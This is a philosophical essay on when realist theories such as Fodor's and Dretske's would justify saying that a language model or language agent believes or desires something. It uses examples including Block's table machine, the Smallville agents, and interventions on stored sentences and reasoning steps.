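# Realist criteria for attributing belief and desire to language models

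## What it means for a realist to attribute too much

A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition, which is roughly what a declarative sentence expresses and can be true or false. Examples include believing that it is raining, wanting it to rain, doubting that it will and fearing that it might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. To believe something in this sense is just to take it to be the case, which doesn't require faith. Most beliefs are mundane, such as people's beliefs that they have heads or that there is a mug on the desk. A belief is mistaken if its proposition is false, but a desire is not, so someone can want rain on a dry day without making a mistake.

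People now ascribe these states to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate text by predicting one small piece after another. When a user asks for the capital of France and the model answers "Paris", it seems natural to say that the model believes that Paris is the capital of France. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that even the milder "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" casts the program as a speaker with intentions. It also matters in practice which attitude we ascribe. Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

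Whether the report about Paris is true depends on what believing is. Representational realism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires only if it has internal states with content that cause its behaviour in the right way. The content of a state is what it represents, and the vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content, as ink on paper carries the content of a sentence. Jerry Fodor, a prominent realist, thought of beliefs as sentences in an inner code, while Fred Dretske, another, built them up from internal states whose function is to track the surroundings. By the estimate of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a majority of contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this picture. Over-attribution is ascribing to a system a belief or desire that it does not have. On a realist view, this can happen even when the ascription predicts everything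 the system does, a possibility that the main rival view almost entirely rules out.

### Belief as successful prediction

Daniel Dennett gave the classic statement of the rival view in *True Believers* (1981), which describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works out the result from the thing's make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the make-up and assumes the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict this way when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicts what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. A chess player takes this stance when he expects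 a program to leave a knight alone because the program "knows" that taking it would lose it a rook, and often no other method is practical.

Many people would accept all this as a convenient way of talking. Freire and colleagues treat the stance as a pragmatic strategy that assumes nothing about the real nature of the system. *True Believers* makes a much stronger claim. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in volume is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and there is nothing more to being one. To believe a particular proposition is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. Lederman and Mahowald call this idea interpretationism, and in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* they explain what it would mean for language models. A model has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the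 hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well, and nobody needs to find an internal correlate for any of them.

On such a view, a useful attribution can hardly be an error, because its usefulness makes it true, but some mistakes remain possible. Dennett considers a lectern that "believes" it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but everyone already knew it would, so the stance adds no predictive power and the lectern does not qualify as a believer. Dennett also thinks it too generous to credit a thermostat with beliefs about heat, since the same device, attached to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank. He holds that the stance's success is an objective matter. He argues that Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone would still miss a real pattern, for example that indefinitely many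 different finger movements all count as ordering the same 500 shares.

On this view, an attribution cannot be false if it predicts very well and gives something that no simpler description gives. For example, if treating the model as a believer about Paris lets a user predict its answers about embassies, train journeys and the French parliament, no further fact inside the machine could show the user to be wrong. One tries to interpret parts of an object's machinery as representations only after this strategy works on it. Dennett expected some loose version of Fodor's inner code to prove correct for human brains, but as a discovery about how brains produce the pattern, not as part of what believing is.

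### A machine that looks everything up

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that illustrates the realist's reply. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing, so a large and clever team could in principle list all those in which one party's contributions make sense. The machine stores this list. When a judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the next line from one of them. It continues this way for the hour, replying sensibly to whatever the judge types. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and credits any clever pun it makes to the programmer who wrote it.

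When asked for the capital of France, this machine prints "Paris". It behaves like someone who believes that Paris is the capital, and the intentional stance would predict its behaviour well. But no state in the machine plays the causal role of that belief. Its replies to questions about the capital and about where the French parliament meets are stored as separate entries. The people who wrote the entries understood how they were connected, but nothing in the machine connects them. Block was arguing against a behavioural definition of intelligence, meaning the possession of thought or reason, and not against an account of belief in particular, but a realist can fairly easily extend the point to belief.

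Nobody could build the machine. On one deliberately rough count, there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation takes about a hundred of them. That makes (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a claim about what intelligence consists in has to hold in every possible case, so a merely possible counterexample refutes it. Amending the definition so that sensible replies count only if the system avoids this combinatorial explosion would concede Block's point that the definition needs a condition on internal processing.

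Dennett partly answers this in *True Believers*, where he argues that versatile behaviour puts "a severe constraint" on what can be inside a genuine believer, and that a finite brain must somehow represent things compactly to avoid the same explosion. So the two sides may seldom disagree about actual machines, but they disagree about why internal structure matters. Dennett thinks it explains how a believer manages to behave as it does, while the realist thinks it is part of what makes the attribution true.

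Language models are not literally table machines. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) explains that they memorise some passages of their training text word for word but also produce text that appears nowhere in it, and that their capacity to memorise is limited. So the thought experiment does not settle whether a language model has beliefs, but it does give the realist a reason to ask how the model arrives at "Paris".

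### From text to answer

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the next steps clearly in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. If the input is "The capital of France is", the list for "is" at first carries information only about that word. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to each token's list some information from the tokens before it, so the list for "is" can come to reflect that the sentence is about France and its capital. A small network then transforms each list further, and the result goes to the next layer. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute a probability for every token that might follow, including a high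 one for "Paris". The program picks a likely token, adds it to the input and repeats the process.

The model's activations are the temporary numbers it computes while processing an input, and they differ from one input to the next. Its weights are the numbers that determine how each layer turns one set of activations into the next, and they stay the same whatever the user types. In pretraining, developers run the model on enormous amounts of text and gradually adjust the weights so that it predicts the next token better. In later training, they adjust the weights again, using sample conversations and ratings of the model's answers, to turn a program that only continues text into a helpful assistant.

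Philosophers distinguish two ways of having a belief, and the distinction seems to fit this division. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. While she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, the belief may be at the front of her mind, which makes it an occurrent belief. The rest of the time it is a standing, or dispositional, belief. People still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep. Chalmers matches standing attitudes to a network's weights and occurrent ones to its activations. The weights persist while the model is idle and leave it ready to produce the relevant activations, which exist only while it works on an input. Some experimenters focus on occurrent beliefs. For example, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in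 Large Language Models*, treat beliefs as internal representations that arise in response to a given input.

The match is rough. When a user types that the key is in the chest, the model gets new information but its weights don't change. If the model then believes anything about the key, only its activations hold that belief. The weights that produce the answer "Paris" also help produce answers on thousands of other subjects, so a standing belief about Paris need not have its own separate set of weights.

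### Four ways to be wrong about Paris

Suppose someone says a language model believes that Paris is the capital of France, and the model's answers fit this claim in every conversation. For a realist, the claim can still be false in four ways.

There may be nothing inside the system that carries the content, and the table machine is the clearest example. A less extreme case is a model that has learnt to put "Paris" after "the capital of France is" much as it might learn to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", to borrow an example from Millière and Buckner. Such a model would have learnt which word follows a string of words, but would have no state that represented a fact about France. Having the right concepts would not be enough either. Chalmers notes that a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, a model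 with active representations of Paris, France and capitals could be representing that Paris is the capital, that it is not, or nothing so definite.

A realist can also attribute too much when the model has a relevant state but its content differs from the one attributed. A state taken to represent that Paris is the capital of France might instead represent that Paris is the country's best-known city. A model that relied on the corresponding state to name each country's capital would be right about France but wrong about Australia, where the best-known city is Sydney and the capital is Canberra. Or the state might represent only that people usually write "Paris" at this point in a sentence. Such errors are easy to make from outside because two contents that go together in every case anyone has checked fit the data equally well. Millière and Buckner illustrate the problem with a state in a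 frog's brain that flies set off, and occasionally a bee does too. The frog is wrong about the bee only if the state means "fly" rather than "fly or bee". A theory of content has to determine which it means, since a state that could not be mistaken would not represent anything.

A state can also have exactly the right content and do nothing. An observer may be able to read a fact off a network's activations although that fact plays no part in producing the output. Millière and Buckner illustrate the difference with grammar. Suppose that a model's activations show whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. To find out whether the model uses this information, one removes it, leaves the rest alone and checks whether the verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. In the case of Paris, the model's activations would carry the information that Paris is the capital, while the word "Paris"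 came out by another route, such as a verbal habit. Altering the state would leave the answer as it was. Realists hold that beliefs cause what people say and do, so an idle state is not a belief, however accurate it is. (Dretske asked for more still, namely that the state cause behaviour because of what it indicates.)

The error that is probably hardest to spot is mistaking another attitude for belief. In this case, the state carries the content that Paris is the capital and shapes what the model writes, but it does so as a supposition or pretence. Chalmers stresses that the same proposition can be the object of a belief, a goal or a supposition, with very different results. If a user asks for a story in which the French government has moved to Lyon, a state with the content that Lyon is the capital may well govern every sentence the model writes, but nobody would conclude that the model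 believes it. The same could be true of Paris. Perhaps the model is writing lines for a knowledgeable assistant, and that character, not the model, takes Paris to be the capital. Freire and colleagues report a proposal by Murray Shanahan and colleagues to understand dialogue with language models in general as role-play.

Whether the state is a belief depends on the role it plays elsewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a representation has a "belief-like" role if it is ready for use in any relevant inference and in working out how to get what one wants. A belief that Paris is the capital should affect how the model plans someone's visit to the French parliament as well as how it answers a quiz. It should also persist after the story ends, unlike a supposition, which lapses when the supposing stops.

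### Attributing too little

These criteria do not favour attributing few beliefs. Block thinks human judges err in both directions, being too liberal with clever but mindless programs and too chauvinist with machines whose style of thought seems mechanical. He imagines Martians who behave just as humans do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and calls it crude chauvinism to deny them intelligence for that reason. The argument from the table machine rules out one sort of process without requiring that the process be like a human's. A realist who finds that a model stores geographical information in an unfamiliar format therefore does not yet have a reason to stop attributing beliefs about geography to it.

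A system can have a belief without showing it, just as it can seem to have a belief it lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a Muscovite who believes in 1937 that Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet about it. Similarly, a user might instruct a model to answer every geography question incorrectly. The model would never print "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but a state with the content that Paris is the capital might still influence its answers by steering it away from the right one. Someone with only the transcripts might conclude that the model had no such belief, and by the realist's criteria that could be a mistake.

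Under-attribution also comes from confusing a model's training objective with a full description of what the model does. Some people argue that because pretraining adjusts a model only to predict the next token, the model does nothing else and so cannot believe anything. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The inference also leaves out later training, which has other objectives.

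Some of the disagreement is about the word "belief", which for many people implies a mind. Chalmers proposes a looser category, generalised propositional attitudes, which plausibly includes even a thermostat's representing that the temperature is 60 degrees and aiming at 70. It can then be too strong to say that a model believes something but still correct to say that the model represents it.

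## Fodor's three conditions and the systems that store beliefs as sentences

Jerry Fodor wrote *Psychosemantics* (1987) to defend commonsense psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. He thought that very many of these explanations were literally true and that a respectable science of the mind could keep them. He held that a psychological theory endorses beliefs and desires if it posits states that are semantically evaluable, have causal powers, and largely obey the generalisations implicit in commonsense psychology. *Staving Off Catastrophe*, a review of the book by Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), quotes these three conditions in full.

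A state is semantically evaluable if it can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. Suppose Ann believes that the shop closes at five and wants to buy bread. Her belief is false if the shop closes at six, and her desire is satisfied if she buys a loaf. A headache can't be any of these, so it fails this condition even if it affects what she does.

The requirement that beliefs and desires have causal powers rules out descriptions that fit a thing's behaviour without identifying anything that produces it. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn give the example of a river, which can be described as wanting to reach the sea, and therefore as wanting to get halfway there, then halfway again, and so on. But no state representing these goals helps to make the river flow, whereas such states do help to cause what people do.

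The generalisations of commonsense psychology are rules of thumb that people rely on without stating them. Someone who wants bread and thinks she can get it only at the shop will tend to go there, unless she wants something else more. If she believes the shop closes at five and notices it is half past five, she will tend to conclude that it is shut. If she sees new hours on the door, she will tend to change her mind about the closing time. These generalisations need only be "largely" true, which leaves room for forgetfulness and bad reasoning, though the condition doesn't specify how much.

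Fodor stipulated these conditions without arguing for them, remarking that squabbling about intuitions struck him as "vulgar". Someone with a different idea of belief can therefore reject them. For machines, the requirement to fit commonsense psychology probably matters most. Dennett's *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988) asked where Fodor would place someone who accepted inner states with content and causal powers but thought them too unlike beliefs and desires to vindicate commonsense psychology. By Fodor's stipulation, such a person accepts representations but not beliefs. A language model may well contain many states of this kind. One might represent that a sentence has a plural subject, make the model choose a plural verb and do nothing else. It would be accurate and affect the output, but hardly anyone would call it a belief.

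### Sentences in the head

Fodor also had a theory of what meets the conditions in human beings. According to the language of thought hypothesis, people think in an inner code whose words combine into sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the account of belief that goes with it in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*. Slightly simplified, it is:

x believes that p if and only if some inner symbol S means that p and x stands in relation B to S.

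B is the belief-like role, meaning how the thinker uses the symbol in reasoning and planning. The formula for desire replaces B with another relation, D. Philosophers often picture the two roles as boxes. If the inner sentence THE SHOP IS OPEN is in Ann's belief box, she believes that the shop is open, and if the same sentence is in her desire box, she wants it to be open. The boxes are only placeholders, and Fodor left it to psychology to discover exactly what the roles are.

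On this theory, thinking is a causal sequence of such symbols. Fodor used an idea from logic to explain how a physical process can respect meaning. A machine might have the rule that whenever it holds a string of the form "P and Q", it writes P on a new line. Given "the shop is open and the bank is shut", it writes "the shop is open". It responds only to the shape of the string and would do the same in a language nobody understood, yet whenever the original string is true, so is the new one. With enough well-chosen rules of this kind, a machine can move from truths to further truths much as if it understood them. Fodor thought this was how a physical thing could be rational.

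The obvious worry is that if form does all the causing, meaning does none. When Ann sets out for the shop and not the post office, it seems to matter that her intention is about the shop. Fodor tried at length to answer this, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy his answer is widely thought to have problems, and some philosophers now hold that a computation can be sensitive to meaning as well as form. The worry carries over to machines. Someone may show that a stored symbol has a meaning and that it causes an output without showing that it causes the output because of its meaning. Fodor's three conditions do not explicitly ask for this, whereas Dretske's account does. (Fodor had a separate theory of how simple symbols get their meaning, based on their causal links to things in the world.)

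### The chess program and its queen

Dennett raised a well-known objection in a review of Fodor's earlier book *The Language of Thought* (1975). A designer of chess programs had told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing the program explicitly represented meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from computations about other matters. Dennett saw no reason to expect that what we say about people's beliefs would correspond any more directly to what psychologists would find in their heads.

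Fodor replied by distinguishing representations from the rules a system uses to handle them. The chess program represents positions on the board and perhaps some rules for moving pieces. It never consults a rule about bringing out the queen, so his theory does not predict that it contains one. Similarly, most people can infer that the shop is shut from "if it is past five, the shop is shut" and "it is past five" without representing the rule of inference they follow.

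Fodor made a similar concession about beliefs that people have never used. In some sense most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but few have ever had an inner sentence with that content. Fodor applied his theory only to core cases, in which an attitude is an active cause in a mental process. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". On his view, once a person uses the belief about elephants to answer a question, that person must have a symbol with the right content.

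The reply rules out the explanation that the program moved its queen because it consulted a belief that queens should come out early, but it does not dispute the designer's similar-sounding prediction. Attributions to language models can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model gives shorter answers to messages typed without capital letters, and a user says it thinks casual writers want short answers. That attribution may predict the model's replies very well. On Fodor's view, it explains a reply only if a state with that content arises while the model processes the message and helps produce the reply. The tendency might instead be built into the weights, as the queen's early moves are built into the chess program.

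For the same reason, a belief about Paris does not need its own sentence in a model's weights. The theory requires an explicit representation only when the belief is active, so a follower of Fodor should look mainly at the activations. This could make the theory impossible to refute, because whenever nobody can find the symbol, a defender can say that the attitude was not active. To avoid this, the defender needs a way to tell whether an attitude is active without assuming the theory.

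### Whether thoughts need parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument for an inner language starts from the observation that no native English speaker knows how to say that John loves the girl without also knowing how to say that the girl loves John. A traveller who had memorised a phrase book could know one sentence without the other, because each entry can be learned separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn call the native speaker's ability systematic, and they argue that thought is systematic too. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They expect the same of animals. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

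Their explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts. If JOHN, LOVES and THE GIRL are separate symbols, and each means the same wherever it occurs, then a thinker who can build one thought can also build the other. If each thought were a single symbol without parts, it would be a coincidence that people who can think one can always think the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn directed this argument against connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple connected units, much like the artificial neural networks from which language models descend. They did not deny that a network could behave systematically, but objected that nothing about networks as such requires it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a population whose language has only the sentences aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store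 the four as a list, but that would not explain why everyone in the population has all of them, since a list of three would work just as well.

It is not clear that symbols do much better. As *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports, Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that a machine with symbols for John, Mary and loving might be able to represent John's loving Mary but not Mary's loving John. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that a symbol system can have such gaps, but reply that someone would have to add a special restriction to produce them. Other critics offer networks a different kind of structure. Paul Smolensky proposed combining a vector, or list of numbers, for each thing with a vector for its role. "John loves the girl" then becomes

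John ⊗ lover + girl ⊗ beloved,

where ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. Exchanging John and the girl gives the reverse thought. John is not literally a piece of the resulting pattern, but further computation can recover him from it. Fodor accepted that such patterns have parts only "in an extended sense".

Systematicity is best treated as a hypothesis about how human and animal minds work, not as a condition on having beliefs. Fodor and Pylyshyn call it an empirical question whether animals think systematically, and they argue that symbols built from parts best explain the systematicity they take actual minds to have. None of the three conditions in *Psychosemantics* mentions sentence-like structure. Dennett noted that Fodor put his arguments for a language of thought in an appendix and that they were independent of the main case. A machine could therefore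 have beliefs without thinking in sentences. Gaps in what it can represent would still be informative. If a model could use "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John", its state might represent only that John, the girl and love were somehow related.

### Who saved whom

Language models now combine ideas well, judging by their output. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that networks do about as well as people when researchers hold both to the same standards. One of their examples is a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to appear in a model's training data. They also acknowledge a remaining gap, since a misspelling or a change in capitalisation can alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways.

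Some tests still show a sharp decline as the number of parts grows. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) describes web tasks built from familiar components, with 100 tasks of each size. As tasks grew from three components to eight, success fell from 85% to 19% for Qwen3-8B and from 97% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini, both fairly small models. The added chances to fail in a longer task would not explain the whole drop. If each component had carried a fixed, independent risk of failure, the results at three components would imply success rates of about 65% and 92% at eight. A method introduced in the paper raised success at eight components to 61% and 88%, so the low scores were not a fixed limit of the models.

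Such results do not settle Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of what explains systematic behaviour. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) warns that a model's success can also mislead, because the supposedly new combinations may have appeared in its pretraining data. A realist would rather know whether a model that processes "John loves the girl" enters a state that represents who loves whom.

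Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* For each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", they compared the activations it produced with those for two variants. "The author was saved by the lawyer" describes the same event in a different grammatical form, and "The author saved the lawyer" keeps the form but reverses the roles. In all four models, the activations for the original were closer to those for the reversed sentence than to those for the sentence with the same meaning. People rated the sentence with the same meaning as more similar to the original.

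The researchers then checked whether a few of the activations carried information about roles. They used 1,200 sentences about giving, in twelve constructions, and trained a classifier to tell whether two sentences had the same giver and recipient. The classifier found little such information. But some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, tracked the roles in BERT, the only model in which the researchers could run this test.

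These results are weaker evidence against role representations than they may seem. A pattern of activations can carry the information that the lawyer did the saving even if most of its numbers reflect grammar. The classifier may also have missed this information, because it was linear and worked on the difference between two patterns. For example, if one activation is +1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman does, the difference is 0 for sentences that match and either +2 or −2 for sentences that don't, and no single cut-off separates 0 from both. The models were also small, dated from 2023 or earlier, and had not been further trained as assistants. So the study does not show that current models fail to represent who did what, though it does give reason not to assume that a model represents an event just because it has read a sentence about it.

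### An agent with a text file

Language agents seem to make this search through activations unnecessary. A language agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and act, usually with stored text as memory. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that these agents meet all three of Fodor's conditions. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, which Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals, and the program records what the inhabitant observes as English sentences in a "memory stream". The language model rates the memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, and the program adds all of this to the memory stream. One agent, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents,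 asked what they would like to do there and added their suggestions to its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it hard to deny that these agents have beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense. English sentences are semantically evaluable, the sentences in an agent's memory affect what it does, and one can reason about its behaviour from its beliefs and desires. They conclude that the agents have a language of thought and that it is English.

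Suppose such an agent has the goal of buying bread. In the morning it passes the shop, and the program stores the sentence "The shop closes at five". At ten past five the program puts the goal, the time and the relevant memories into a single prompt and asks the model what to do. The model writes "Wait until tomorrow", and the agent stays at home. Ann would have reasoned in much the same way. The stored sentence is true or false depending on the shop's hours, and it appears to be part of the reason the agent stayed at home.

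It is less clear that the sentence behaves as a belief should. Fodor's condition concerns the stored sentence itself, whereas Dennett would be satisfied if an observer could predict the agent by reasoning from its beliefs and desires. For Fodor, the sentence should also affect whether the agent advises a neighbour to hurry and whether it goes to the bank before the shop, and it should lose its influence when the agent sees new opening hours. If the program adds "The shop closes at six" but keeps the old sentence, the agent's actions may depend on which of the two it retrieves. A few such lapses would not matter, since people have them too. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides about the debate, reports a related doubt from the philosopher Patrick Butlin. He accepts that these agents represent goals, but considers it an open question whether a model trained to predict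 text has learnt to reason about how to achieve them.

The agent's desires fit Fodor's theory less well than its beliefs do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify a desire with a sentence in memory that begins "You desire that". On Fodor's theory, a symbol counts as a desire because of how the thinker uses it, and Ann could have a sentence about her own desires in her belief box. So if the agent's stored sentence is a desire, that is because the program and the model use it to choose what the agent does, not because it begins with "You desire that".

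Thinking in a language also differs from reading it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the language of thought hold that people do not read or interpret their inner sentences. The sentences are the medium of thought, and if people had to interpret them, they might need another inner language to do it in. The agent's file is more like a diary, because the model has to read it. Before "The shop closes at five" can affect a plan, the model has to turn it into activations, and the plan depends on what those activations represent. If the file contains "Ann owes Bob five pounds" and the model's activations do not distinguish debtor from creditor, the agent may ask the wrong person for money even though its file is accurate. Block's table machine also stores a great many English sentences, but they do not give it beliefs.

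English would be an awkward inner code in any case. A rule that shortens "P and Q" to P works when P and Q are separate statements, such as one about a shop and one about a bank. But Fodor and Pylyshyn note that it does not turn "John and Mary are friends" into anything sensible about John, and that a red, white and blue flag is not a blue flag. They infer that either English is not the language of thought or, if it is, the relation between form and meaning is subtler in the language of thought than in logic. When a language model handles such sentences correctly, as it usually does, the processing happens in the network, not in the file of stored sentences.

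### Changing the sentence

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini infer the causal role of the stored sentences from the design of the program. The design ensures that a sentence enters the prompt when the program retrieves it, but not that the model's plan depends on it. An experimenter could test this by copying the agent at ten past five and changing "five" to "six" in one copy's stored sentence. Because the program picks its words partly by chance, she would have to run both copies many times. If the agent nearly always stayed at home with "five" and nearly always set out with "six", the sentence would have affected the plan in a way that fits its meaning. An unchanged plan at noon would show nothing, because the agent then has good reason to go whichever sentence it has stored.

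She should also change the words without changing the meaning. "The shop shuts at 17:00" should keep the agent at home just as "The shop closes at five" does. If it didn't, the agent might be responding to a familiar string of words rather than to the fact they express.

The same argument applies to a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each written step joins the model's input, so it could serve as a short-lived memory. Suppose a user asks whether there is still time to buy bread, and the model writes that the shop closes at five, it is now ten past five, and so it is too late. An experimenter can stop the model after it mentions the closing time, change "five" to "six" and let it continue. Or she can delete that step, have the model write many replacements, and compare the answers that follow. Resampling, as this second method is called, avoids inserting a sentence the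 model would never have written.

If the answer stays the same, the model may have produced it while processing the question, without relying on the written reasoning. It may also have taken the closing time from somewhere else, such as an earlier note to buy bread before five. Or it may have corrected "six" back to "five", in which case the altered step affected the model without changing the answer. To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenter can change every copy of the closing time at once and check whether the model corrects it in what it writes next.

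If the answer still does not depend on the written step, a realist should conclude that this step is not the belief that produced the answer, even if it looks like a reasonable justification. The model may still believe that the shop closes at five, because its activations may carry that content independently of the written step, for instance if it learnt the shop's hours in training. One case in which a stored sentence has no effect also does not show that it has no causal powers, since Ann's belief about the shop makes no difference to most of what she does. But if the sentence made no difference in any situation where the closing time mattered, it would be a record of the shop's hours and not one of the agent's beliefs.

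## Dretske on beliefs as indicators and desires as reinforcers

Two of Fodor's conditions are that a belief has a meaning and that it has effects. Fred Dretske also wanted a belief to have its effects because of what it means. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the book that sets out his theory of belief and desire, he gave the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her singing has both a meaning and an effect, but the meaning of the words has nothing to do with why the glass shatters. In a later paper, quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, he remarked that he failed to see why beliefs would be worth having if their effects didn't depend on their meaning.

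Physiology seems to leave meaning no role in explaining behavior. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) retells Dretske's example of a man who walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and thinks there is still a beer in the fridge. His muscles contract because his nervous system sends them signals, and a complete account of those signals need not mention beer. Dretske thought both explanations could be true, and to show how, he asked how a brain state comes to mean anything.

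### Indicators and their functions

Smoke indicates fire, and a wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of strong growth. For Dretske, a state C indicates a condition F if, given certain background conditions, F is certain to hold whenever C occurs:

P(F | C) = 1.

The background conditions can be quite local. In Dretske's neighbourhood only people ring doorbells, so a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* repeats his joke that if people started making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels would ring them too, and a ringing bell would no longer indicate that someone was at the door.

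An earlier version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives Dretske's reason for requiring a probability of 1, which is a very strict standard. Suppose 0.9 were enough, and that it rained 90% of the times one state occurred and was windy 90% of the times another did. If the states' errors were independent, it would be both rainy and windy only 81% of the times both states occurred, so the pair would not be an indicator even though each state was. Fodor replied that this is not a problem if each state gets its meaning separately and keeps it when the two combine.

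Indication alone is not belief, because beliefs can be false and a state cannot indicate a condition that doesn't hold. Indicators are also very common, and each indicates many things. In a dry region, for example, a wide tree ring indicates both a wet year and a year of strong growth.

Dretske therefore added the idea of a function. A thing can have a function and fail to perform it, as a diseased heart fails to pump blood properly. On his account, C represents F if C has the function of indicating F, and it misrepresents if it occurs when F does not hold. For example, a thermostat contains a two-metal strip that bends as the temperature changes. The strip has the function of indicating the room's temperature because an engineer put it there to do so. If someone warms the strip with a cigarette lighter, it misrepresents the room's temperature.

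No engineer assembled the brain, so its states need some other source of functions. Dretske proposed that learning could be one.

### A rat, a light and a bar

Suppose a hungry rat lives in a box with a light and a bar. Pressing the bar produces food only when the light is on. Let C be a state of the rat's visual system that indicates that the light is on, and let M be the movement of pressing the bar.

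At first C has no influence on M, and the rat does nothing in particular when it sees the light. Eventually it happens to press the bar while the light is on, and food arrives. After this has happened a number of times, C begins to cause M, and the rat presses whenever the light comes on. Dretske calls this process recruitment. Learning has given C control over M because C indicates the light. If C had occurred at random, pressing when it occurred would have brought food no more often than pressing at other times, and the rat would not have formed the link.

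In being recruited, C acquires the function of indicating that the light is on. It now represents this, and because it also steers what the rat does, Dretske counts it as a belief, if only a very simple one. Slightly adapted, the definition in Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, is:

C represents that F if and only if learning recruited C to cause some movement because C indicated that F.

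The rat can now make a mistake. Suppose that, once the rat is trained, an experimenter stimulates its visual system in the dark, causing C. The rat presses the bar and gets nothing. C still has the function it acquired in training, so the rat falsely believes that the light is on.

However, on the strict definition, C must never occur without the light during training, or learning could not have recruited it as an indicator. After training, it must be able to occur without the light, or the rat could never be wrong. The earlier Stanford entry objects that this requires an unrealistically sharp line between periods of learning and use. The obvious remedy is to count C as an indicator if it is reliable enough. Dretske sometimes wrote as if he accepted this, but he did not develop the idea.

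Recruitment does seem to happen in real nervous systems. Lockery and Stich describe experiments on the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. The slug has more than twenty sensory neurons for this, each of which responds to touch on a particular region. When experimenters paired activity in one of these neurons with a shock to the tail, that neuron came to produce a stronger withdrawal, while a neuron they had not paired with the shock did not. The learning strengthened a connection that already existed and did not create a new one. Lockery and Stich argue that this makes no difference to Dretske, who needs only that a neuron gains control because of what it indicates. (The shock came whatever the slug did, unlike the rat's food, but they think the same explanation applies.)

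### Two questions about a thermostat

When the temperature in Ludwig's house drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the thermostat turns on the heater. Dretske calls the drop in temperature the triggering cause, the event that set the process off. The thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine because somebody connected it to the heater, perhaps years ago. Dretske calls this the structuring cause.

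The difference is easier to see when the wiring is unusual. Lockery and Stich imagine sitting in a friend's house on a warm day when the thermostat opens the garage door. Even if a physicist traced every step from the thermostat's bending strip to the door's motor, the guests would still want to know why someone had wired it that way. The owner might have wanted to cool the house, let the dog out in warm weather, or play a joke.

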